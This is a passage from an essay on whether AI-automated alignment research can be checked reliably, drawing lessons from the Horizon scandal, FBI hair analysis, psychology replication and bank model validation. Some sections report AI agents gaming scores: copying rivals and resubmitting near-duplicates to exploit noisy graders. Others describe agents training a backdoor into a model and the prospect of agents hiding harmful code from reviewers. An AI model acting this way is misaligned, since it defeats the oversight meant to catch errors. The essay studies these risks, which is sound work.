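The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, because no experiment will settle the question before they need an answer.

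Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science. Researchers have taught models bad behavior to see whether an audit could find it, and have altered a model's internal workings to test theories of how it reaches an answer. People have a good record of evaluating similar work in physics and biology. In some ways AI is easier to study, since researchers can look inside a model, rerun it under slightly different conditions and finish an experiment in hours. AI companies also have a commercial reason to solve much of the problem of evaluating research, because they need to evaluate agents' work to automate the rest of their research.

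Carlsmith is right that a field can be checked even when it relies on fuzzy judgement. Biologists, for example, often disagree about how to interpret experiments, and then run more of them. But Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith also accepts that a flawed safety case might leave no chance to try again, while a flawed attempt to make a model more capable usually wastes only time and money.

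Carlsmith and the institute therefore disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument as a reason for choosing their ten failures, for which they use a benchmark instead of fallible human judgment to test whether a fix works. They say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better.

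The two Anthropic studies provide strong evidence that agents can improve a score people have chosen, and reasonable evidence that the improvement often extends to related tests. Neither study had an agent decide whether a model was safe to release, or whether the chosen tests covered the dangers that matter. Bowkis and colleagues address those decisions, but they offer an argument and examples rather than a measured error rate. Carlsmith's argument covers the large area in between, where experiments can correct a researcher's judgement, and relies mainly on the record of other sciences.

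For now, people make most of the broad judgements. Google found in October that some parts of its AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. The risk of undetected error would grow if agents began to design benchmarks as well as improve scores on them, because a flaw in a benchmark affects all the research that relies on it.

A benchmark also cannot reveal a problem that nobody has thought to measure. Cheng's example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. That matters to anyone who reads the reasoning for signs of cheating, but nobody knew about it when the model came out because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

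Researchers may be able to learn some of what an accident would teach them without having one. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in research and seeing whether reviewers with AI assistance can find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them. They would also have agents redo completed projects. Researchers would already know the right answers, but the results would be too recent to appear in the agents' training data.

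Trials in which one team plants mistakes for a team of reviewers to find could prove a check inadequate, and a lab could repeat them each year to see whether its reviewers were getting worse. They would be most informative about the kinds of mistake that people know how to plant. Both teams could still overlook a mistake unlike those people make, or an assumption that everyone involved shares.

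## Which other fields had failures that went unseen for years?

Unlike aviation and spaceflight, AI labs have had no visible accident, but the same is true of some other fields with weak checks. English courts, the FBI's laboratory and academic psychology relied on faulty evidence for years, with no crash or explosion to alert them. American bank regulators expected hidden errors in banks' mathematical models and wrote guidance on how to look for them.

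### A computer that courts presumed was working

A sub-postmaster runs a local British post office, usually as a self-employed contractor who has to cover any shortfall in the branch's accounts. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters who could not explain them. Elkington reports in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* that courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data.

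English law once had a check against this. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces, barred a computer record from evidence unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the record inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

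In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The commission thought the rule was becoming too hard to satisfy as computers grew more complex. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by mistakes in the data entered. Several large organizations had asked for the repeal, including the Crown Prosecution Service and, in July 1995, the Post Office.

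Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect the next year. According to the official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, courts would now presume that a computer had been working properly. If there was evidence that it might not have been, the party relying on the record would have to prove that it was. A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its faults. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

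Parliament removed the check openly and all at once, so the repeal does not quite fit the definition of verification erosion. But the people responsible do not seem to have thought they were accepting much more risk. According to the Law Gazette, the commission reported that it and the vast majority of those it consulted believed the new arrangement would work fairly. But Christie, in *The Law Commission and section 69*, found that the commission had misunderstood or misrepresented its sources, and two of the three main experts it cited confirmed that it had misrepresented them. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* makes the basic objection that a computer's failure "may well not be obvious."

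It is less clear how many convictions the repeal caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a sub-postmaster. In a press release, the UK government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption would have prevented. Section 69 was also a fairly weak check in practice. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, so a court might well have accepted a Post Office manager's word about Horizon. Section 69 would at least have given defense lawyers a reason to ask for the fault records in every case.

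Sub-postmasters complained about Horizon almost from the start, but they were not believed. Each of them knew only about one branch, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Eventually 555 of them sued together and obtained Fujitsu's internal log of known errors. In December 2019, about twenty years after the first convictions, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defense, Lord Beamish said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

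The presumption remained in place after the scandal. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it, then withdrew the amendment in favor of changes to court rules. Lord Arbuthnot pointed out in the same debate that France, Germany and India all require more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and that their criminal courts still function. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that in May it approved draft rules for consultation, after discussing the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that the computer worked.

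That worry is reasonable, because computer records now appear in a great many prosecutions. The government has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages. This would focus checks on the kind of evidence that had failed.

### Hair under a microscope

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with a suspect's hair under a microscope, looking at features such as color and thickness. The comparison could rule a suspect out or leave them among the possible sources, but it could not identify one person, because nobody knew how many other people had hair that looked the same. In court, examiners often claimed more than this. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes examiners who implied that a hair could have come only from the defendant, and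 others who gave the jury odds that the science did not support. Cross-examination was in principle a check on such claims, but a defense lawyer without a hair expert had little basis for challenging them.

The FBI eventually reviewed old testimony with the Justice Department and two outside organizations, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. It identified nearly 3,000 cases in which examiners might have reported or testified on hair comparisons, and had examined about 500 by March 2015, according to Biometric Update's *FBI made forensic errors in hair analysis for decades*. In 268 of these, an examiner had given trial testimony that helped the case against the defendant. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that the review found erroneous statements in 257 of the 268, or 96 percent, including 33 of the 35 cases in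 which the defendant was sentenced to death. Nine of those defendants had already been executed.

According to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015), 26 of the FBI's 28 examiners had overstated matches in ways that favored prosecutors. The errors found ran in one direction partly because the review looked only at testimony that counted against defendants. Still, because nearly all the examiners made these errors, a second examiner from the same unit would have been a poor check on the first.

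The 96 percent figure measures how often examiners overstated the evidence, not how often they matched the wrong person. A hair could have come from the defendant even if the examiner exaggerated the certainty. A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle gives a better idea of false matches. They used mitochondrial DNA to retest 80 hairs that examiners had matched under the microscope, and ruled out nine of the matches, or about 11 percent.

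DNA testing had different weaknesses from microscopy, so it could expose errors that a second microscopic examination would have missed. According to NACDL (2015), the FBI was using it routinely on hair by 2000, the cutoff for the cases under review. But adopting a better test for new cases did not correct the old ones. Between 2009 and 2012, DNA evidence helped clear three men in Washington, D.C., whose convictions had involved FBI hair testimony, and The Washington Post investigated the wider problem. The FBI began its broad review only after that. When the results came out, some of the testimony was more than 35 years old, and the most recent was about 15 years old.

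### Psychology repeats its own experiments

The obvious way to check a psychology experiment is to repeat it with new participants, but this can take months, and journals have usually preferred new findings to repetitions. Psychologists therefore checked most papers by having reviewers read the manuscript and by applying a statistical threshold. By convention, a result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time.

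The 5 percent significance threshold is much weaker if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that worked. If they run ten independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A reviewer who sees only the successful analysis can't tell how many others there were.

In November 2011 psychologists began systematically testing their field's published results. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) describes how 270 researchers in the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three journals. They used the original materials where they could and invited the original authors to comment on their plans. They registered each plan publicly before running the study and reported every result, so nobody could hide a failed replication.

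Ninety-seven percent of the original results were significant, compared with 36 percent of the repetitions. Nosek and colleagues calculated that about 89 of the 97 significant results should have been significant again if the original effects were real and as large as reported, but only 35 were. The average effect fell from 0.396 to 0.198, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

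The strongest original results held up best. The repetitions succeeded for 63 percent of the results that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries, but for only two of the eleven that had barely passed the 5 percent threshold. Some of the weakness was therefore visible in the published papers. The collaboration did not conclude that the results that failed to repeat were false, because a repetition can miss a real effect or differ from the original in an important way.

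Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that the project had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with quite high reproducibility. They objected that some repetitions differed greatly from the originals. For example, one study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its repetition asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. About 60 percent of repetitions succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with about 15 percent when they had not. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that unfaithful repetitions had biased the project toward failure.

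This comparison is less damaging than it looks. As deevybee (2018) pointed out, the studies without an endorsement included some whose original authors had not replied. Others might have withheld an endorsement because they doubted their own result would hold. *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) argued that the collaboration's data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and did not yet justify either.

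A larger project has since found a similar pattern. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018. Most of the new studies were easily large enough to detect effects of the original size, yet only 49 percent of the papers held up by the usual test of significance. Success rates by other reasonable measures ranged from 29 to 75 percent, so Gilbert and colleagues were right to distrust any single rate. But it is hard to blame the first project's results mainly on a few careless repetitions.

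The first project's 100 studies dated from 2008, so their weaknesses went unmeasured for about seven years. The project began because researchers had become suspicious of their field's methods, not because of an accident. They organized hundreds of volunteers to test those methods. Volunteers mattered because few psychologists could advance a career by repeating other people's experiments.

### How banks look for errors that stay hidden

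Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. A faulty model can produce plausible numbers for years, and the bank may lend or trade on them until someone notices the error. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, issued guidance on this problem, known as SR 11-7. According to RiskTemplate (2026), insurers and asset managers also drew on it for their own rules.

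SR 11-7 called for validation by people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. Before the bank relied on the model, they should assess its conceptual soundness by examining its theory, assumptions and data. Once the model was in use, the bank should watch for changes in markets or customers that might make it unreliable, and compare it with alternative models. The bank should also compare forecasts with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis. The guidance called this attitude "effective challenge" and said critics needed enough expertise to find a flaw, as well as enough independence to report it and enough influence to get it fixed, both of which NASA's safety staff had lacked.

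Outcomes analysis can take a long time, even with new data every day. Suppose a model estimates a daily loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed on only 1 percent of trading days, or about 2.5 days in a year of 250. International banking rules accept up to four such days a year. Now suppose the portfolio's losses actually exceed the estimate on 2 percent of days.

- With one year of data, the faulty model has a 44 percent chance of showing four bad days or fewer, so it would often pass. A correct model would fail about 11 percent of the time.
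- With four years of data and a limit of 14 bad days, the faulty model would pass only about 10 percent of the time, and a correct one would fail about 8 percent of the time.

A bank can easily use a model for a year without noticing that it understates the frequency of large losses by half. Forecasts about loans that last five or ten years take even longer to test, so banks also need people to examine a model's assumptions.

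Such examinations can still fail under pressure. In January 2012 a JPMorgan office that was exceeding its risk limit won approval for a new model that cut its estimated risk by about half. The bank later found that its reviewers had rushed and that a spreadsheet formula had made the estimate too low by dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The office lost more than $6 billion that year on the trades involved. The bank approved the model nine months after SR 11-7 took effect, so having the guidance in place did not ensure a careful review.

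On April 17, 2026, the banking regulators replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the main kinds of validation but lets banks adapt them more to their own risks. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow it. This gives banks more freedom to drop validation that serves little purpose, but it also weakens a validator's argument for refusing a manager who wants a quick approval.

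The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of them. In the meantime, banks have to work out many of the problems themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Rules for credit models might fit an AI agent badly, so the exclusion is understandable, but it leaves out systems whose errors may be especially hard to find.

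### How much time was there to find the error?

People in each of these fields eventually found errors without waiting for an accident, but their methods relied on evidence that an AI lab may not have.

| Field | Delay before exposure | What exposed the errors | What made this possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 20 years | A group lawsuit | People who knew they were innocent, and fault records that they could obtain through the courts |
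| FBI hair comparison | About 15 to more than 35 years | DNA testing, then a review of old cases with outside lawyers | Stored hairs, trial transcripts and a better test |
| Psychology | About 7 years for the first 100 studies | Systematic repetition | Published methods and volunteers outside the original teams |
| Bank models | Often a year or more | Comparison of forecasts with outcomes | A later result that shows whether the forecast was right |

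These delays probably make hidden errors look easier to find than they are, because we can only list failures that someone has exposed. Sub-postmasters knew first-hand that the accounts were wrong and had strong reasons to fight, but if a lab misreads a safety experiment, there may be no victim who knows about the mistake and wants to prove it. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the experiment if the lab hasn't published it or if only its staff can use the model.

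A lab also has no equivalent of DNA testing for hidden goals, and it can't safely wait for the outcome the way a bank can wait to see whether borrowers repay.

AI labs could also have far less time to find an error. Innocent people suffered for years while the courts relied on Horizon, and some of the damage was irreversible, but Horizon did not help to write its own replacement, as an AI model can. If a lab replaced its leading model every six months, an error that lasted as long as those in the first 100 psychology studies would pass through fourteen models. The later models might be more capable and more widely used, and by then much of the lab's other research could depend on the error.

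But labs can check some results much faster. The psychology project took almost four years, partly because it had to organize teams and recruit human participants. A lab can rerun many AI experiments within hours or days if it has kept the code, data and model. The FBI's experience suggests that labs should recheck old results when they develop a better test. Otherwise, a lab could use the new test on its latest model while still relying on earlier research that would fail it.

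## What happens when output grows faster than the people who check it?

An AI lab can recheck an old result within hours, but the same speed lets it produce new results faster than anyone can read them. Aircraft regulators have a milder version of this problem. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an airliner that first flew in 1967, so the FAA examined a new version about once every four years, and even at that pace it relied on Boeing's employees for some of the work. Once the FAA has approved a design, Boeing can build thousands of copies, and inspectors only have to compare each one with the approved drawings. In an AI lab, almost every code change and every experiment is a small new design that needs its own review.

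A lab's output also grows with its computing power, because more chips can run more AI agents. The number of people who can judge the agents' work grows only as fast as the lab can hire and train them. This difference in growth gives AI labs a reason to weaken their checks. NASA did not have that reason, since the volume of work had little to do with the loss of Challenger.

### How much of the work do AI systems do?

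In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company added in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put Claude's share at over 80 percent and the increase per engineer at eightfold. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is large enough that a change in what the company counted may explain part of it. Anthropic had warned in June that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

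Claude increasingly leads research as well as writing code. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

OpenAI reports similar figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents in its research organization worked fewer total hours than people did until June. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday, and researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, working without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks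 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and worst at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

As agents need less help, labs also lose an incidental check on their work. Between February and July, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished successfully, and each time someone had to look at what the agent was doing. Without those interventions, a lab has to schedule such checks if it wants them to happen.

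Progress has not kept up with the volume of code. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders have to take much of this estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers.

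One reason for the gap is that people now use code for jobs they would once have skipped, because it takes much less effort to produce. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were probably well worth making, but somebody had to read them or decide to leave them unread.

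### A team that can read 100 changes a day

Suppose a lab produces 100 code changes a day and has ten reviewers. Each can read ten changes a day, spending about 48 minutes on each, so the team reads everything. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, the team sees one about every ten days and has a chance to stop it.

Now suppose output rises 45-fold, to 4,500 changes a day, and the team stays the same size.

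- The reviewers can read 100 of the 4,500 changes, or 2.2 percent.
- The lab produces 4.5 dangerous changes a day.
- About 4.4 of them pass unread.

If the team reads every change, it has 64 seconds for each. To read them all at the old pace, the lab would need 440 more reviewers. Agents could also become more careful, but the rate of dangerous changes would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 44,000 for only one to pass unread every ten days.

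No lab has published its rate of dangerous changes, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The example also leaves out automated reviewers, and a 45-fold rise in code may not mean 45 times as many changes. But the example understates the problem in one respect, because Anthropic's figure is for code per engineer. If engineers review one another's work, hiring more of them does not reduce the load on each.

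### Sampling instead of reading everything

Factories faced this problem a century ago. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how inspectors could examine a small share of telephone parts and still limit the number of bad ones that reached customers. Under the method they published in 1929, an inspector draws a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective parts. Otherwise, inspectors check every part in the batch. Manufacturers and armies adopted sampling widely, partly because some tests, such as blowing a fuse, destroy the product.

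The precision of random sampling depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 300 random checks estimate the defect rate among 4.5 million changes about as precisely as among 4,500. A lab that only wants to know how common a defect is therefore does not need more reviewers as its output grows.

If a lab checks n randomly chosen changes and finds no defects, it can be 95 percent confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a fraction p of all changes is defective, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

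| Defect rate the lab wants to rule out | Clean random checks needed | Working days at 100 checks a day | Dangerous changes per day at that rate, out of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 | 45 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.0045 |

The ten reviewers would need 300 working days, more than a working year, to make the 30,000 checks needed to show that fewer than 1 change in 10,000 is dangerous. Even at that rate, a dangerous change could pass every two or three days. Showing that fewer than one in a million is dangerous would take them about 120 years. If they found one dangerous change in the sample, they would need about 47,000 checks instead of 30,000 to support the 1-in-10,000 bound. The lab would probably also replace its models several times during the 300 days, and an old model's clean record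 would be weak evidence about a new model's work.

Sampling is much better at revealing that a problem exists than at catching every dangerous change. If 1 in 1,000 changes is dangerous, the team has about a 10 percent chance each day of finding one, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within 30 days. By then, some 130 other dangerous changes would have passed unread, but the lab would know it had a problem. NASA learned it had a problem with the O-rings from the second shuttle flight and kept flying, so a warning helps only if the lab has decided in advance how it will respond.

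### When sampling fails

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that nobody can show by testing that software meets the FAA's standard for catastrophic failures, about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run the program for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take over 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. They also considered writing several versions of the program and combining their outputs by vote, but engineers would need just as much testing to show that the versions do not fail together.

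Aviation regulators therefore also examine how engineers specified, designed and reviewed critical software. This is not foolproof either. MCAS worked as its designers had specified, so a random check of its code against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

Most code in an AI lab doesn't need to be nearly this reliable. But some defects are so serious that even one is too many, such as a change that switches off the monitoring of a dangerous model. Dodge and Romig's method controls the average quality of what goes out, which suited a telephone company that could replace a bad part. Controlling the average gives a lab little protection against a defect whose damage it can't reverse.

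Sampling also assumes that nobody is hiding defects from the inspectors. In 2024, someone who had spent about two years earning the trust of a volunteer project slipped a backdoor, a secret means of entry, into XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The attacker disguised most of the malicious code as test data and put a crucial piece only in the packaged releases, not in the public source code. Random checks of the source changes would very likely have missed it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor only because remote logins were taking half a second too long. An AI agent could hide harmful code in similar ways, or spread it across several changes that each look harmless.

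Ordinary mistakes can escape in the same way if reviewers don't recognize them. If reviewers spot only half the dangerous changes they read, the lab needs twice as many checks to support the same bound. If they never recognize a certain kind of mistake, no number of checks will reveal it. A lab could at least estimate what its reviewers miss by running trials with planted mistakes.

AI systems tend to repeat errors that a person might make only once, which helps inspectors. An agent that misunderstands a tool may make the same error in hundreds of changes, and an inspector who finds one can then search for the rest.

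### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on review load comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

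The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Output was also rising for other reasons, and the team's main estimate is that AI caused a roughly 1.5-fold increase. Some of the team's alternative methods gave smaller effects. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and reviewers had longer changes to read as well as more of them.

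| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Judging by the figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 percent of the original volume to 32 percent of a volume three times as large. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This looks a lot like verification erosion, although late in the study the company also began deliberately sending some changes through automatic approval.

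Despite all this, developers did not later undo a larger share of changes. In the week or two after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. Many of the reviews the company lost may have been catching very little.

Reverts, however, capture only the faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change instead of patching it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the data cannot show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reverts can also miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's developers presumably also learn about faults from customers, who complain when the product breaks. If a bug in a lab's safety test makes a model look honest,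 no customer will complain and nobody will have a reason to revert the test.

The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the submitter reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the changes than on whether AI wrote them. Among "fleet operators," roughly the people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already lower than their colleagues' in early 2024, at about 50 percent, before such tools were in use.

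Much of the extra code may never matter to anyone. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in a 2026 study that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If most new code never reaches a user, reviewers of commercial software could leave much of it unread at little risk. Skipping review is less safe in research, because an experiment can change what a lab believes about a model even if its code never becomes part of a product.

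### Two hundred results overnight

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, described three cases that show what reading automated research is like. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a problem for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pull requests, each with a hypothesis and a result. A scoring system graded every submission and ranked it on a leaderboard visible to the agents. A researcher who spent a full working day on 200 submissions would have less than two and a half minutes for each.

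The first task was to teach a model some invented concepts without damaging its other abilities. The researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the steady rise in scores was consistent with that report. But when the team paused the agents' conversations and questioned them about their goals, it found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row so that random variation in the scoring might eventually give one of them a high grade.

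The second task was to train a hidden behavior, or backdoor, into a model so that later training would not remove it. The agents reached the top score almost at once, so they invented harder tests and found a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considered this by far its most successful run, but the agents described their work so densely that the researchers struggled to confirm it was sound.

The third task went badly. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another, so they kept resubmitting it. When the researchers told them to try something new, they made slightly larger edits and then went back to resubmitting. The researcher dismissed a repeat of this run entirely, but the team's questioning revealed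 stretches of real work in it.

The researchers misjudged their experiments in both directions. Arcadia Impact suspects that a person with a firm impression of a run will ask an AI to search the records for what they already expect to find. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the team relied partly on the agents' accounts, which might be false. Repeats of the second and third runs produced much the same strategies and the same failures. If that holds generally, a lab could learn something about many runs by studying one closely.

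### Do reviewers trust machines too much?

People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less carefully, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. Those students missed 41 percent of the events the computer failed to flag, while students without a computer missed 3 percent of the same events. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, that it is worst when people are doing several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not cure it.

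People tend to miss rare defects even when they aren't relying on a computer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Each of the ten reviewers in the example would see a dangerous change about once in a hundred working days, so their attention could easily lapse. Airports deal with this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss.

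Results from students and X-ray images may not carry over to experts reading code, and the evidence from software is ambiguous. At the company that doubled its output, silent approvals may have increased because reviewers came to rely on the automated reviewer, rightly or wrongly, or because they ran out of time. They don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. After the team accounted for author, month and size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. Review became less thorough for all code, which suggests that workload was at least part of the cause.

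### Does the load have to grow?

A lab could accept only as much work as its reviewers can read. In the example, it would have to discard or postpone 98 percent of what its agents produce, and few companies would do that while their rivals did not. A milder policy would let output grow only as fast as the lab improves its reviewing through hiring, better tools or clearer reports from the agents.

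OpenAI's experience in August suggests that partial limits may do little to reduce the amount of work that needs checking. The company restricted experiments with its Astra model on security grounds, and the computing power devoted to such models fell by a further 59 percent in the following week. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. The switch may well have reduced the danger, since the restrictions applied to the model that worried the company, but reviewers would have had nearly as many experiments to check.

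Proposals to slow AI development across the industry have a similar gap. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has suggested that labs adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that this measure doesn't cover the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on capability would give reviewers time to improve their methods, but a lab could still run ten times as many copies of a model that stays below the limit.

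Labs could instead concentrate their checking on the work behind important decisions. The conclusions of Chen and colleagues' study, for example, depended mainly on ten winning methods out of 1,601, so reading those ten carefully would have done most to protect the results from cheating. Labs should be especially suspicious of the winners, since an agent that games the score is more likely to rank near the top. They could also ask for results in a form that people can read quickly. One reader of Arcadia Impact's cases suggested that agents submit written instructions, which a separate agent would have to follow successfully before the work earned any score. A person could then read the instructions instead of the code.

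A lab can't easily know in advance which work matters. A safety test depends on shared code that loads data, runs the model and records its answers, and a mistake in that code can change the result without being visible in the test itself. Unread code can also do harm directly if it has access to important systems, so a lab needs to restrict what that code can reach.

Somebody also has to decide which changes are important enough to read. Like any other check, that decision can become less careful over time, as it did when Boeing left its hazard analysis of MCAS unchanged. Reviewers with 4,500 changes a day and time for 100 would have a strong incentive to call a change minor. A lab could guard against this by reserving some of their time to check a random sample of the changes labeled minor. If the reviewers read 50 important changes and 50 random minor ones a day, and found no mislabeled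 changes in 60 working days, the lab could put the error rate for minor labels below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, four or five important changes could still go unread every day.

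## Can AI do the checking itself?

The shortage of reviewers looks less serious if AI systems can review one another's work. They can read code, repeat experiments and search an argument for flaws, and a lab can run more of them whenever it has more to check. This could make labs less prone to failures of safety checking than the comparison with NASA and Boeing suggests. The five-step pattern starts with a costly check, so the analogy would fail Hesse's test if AI made checking cheap.

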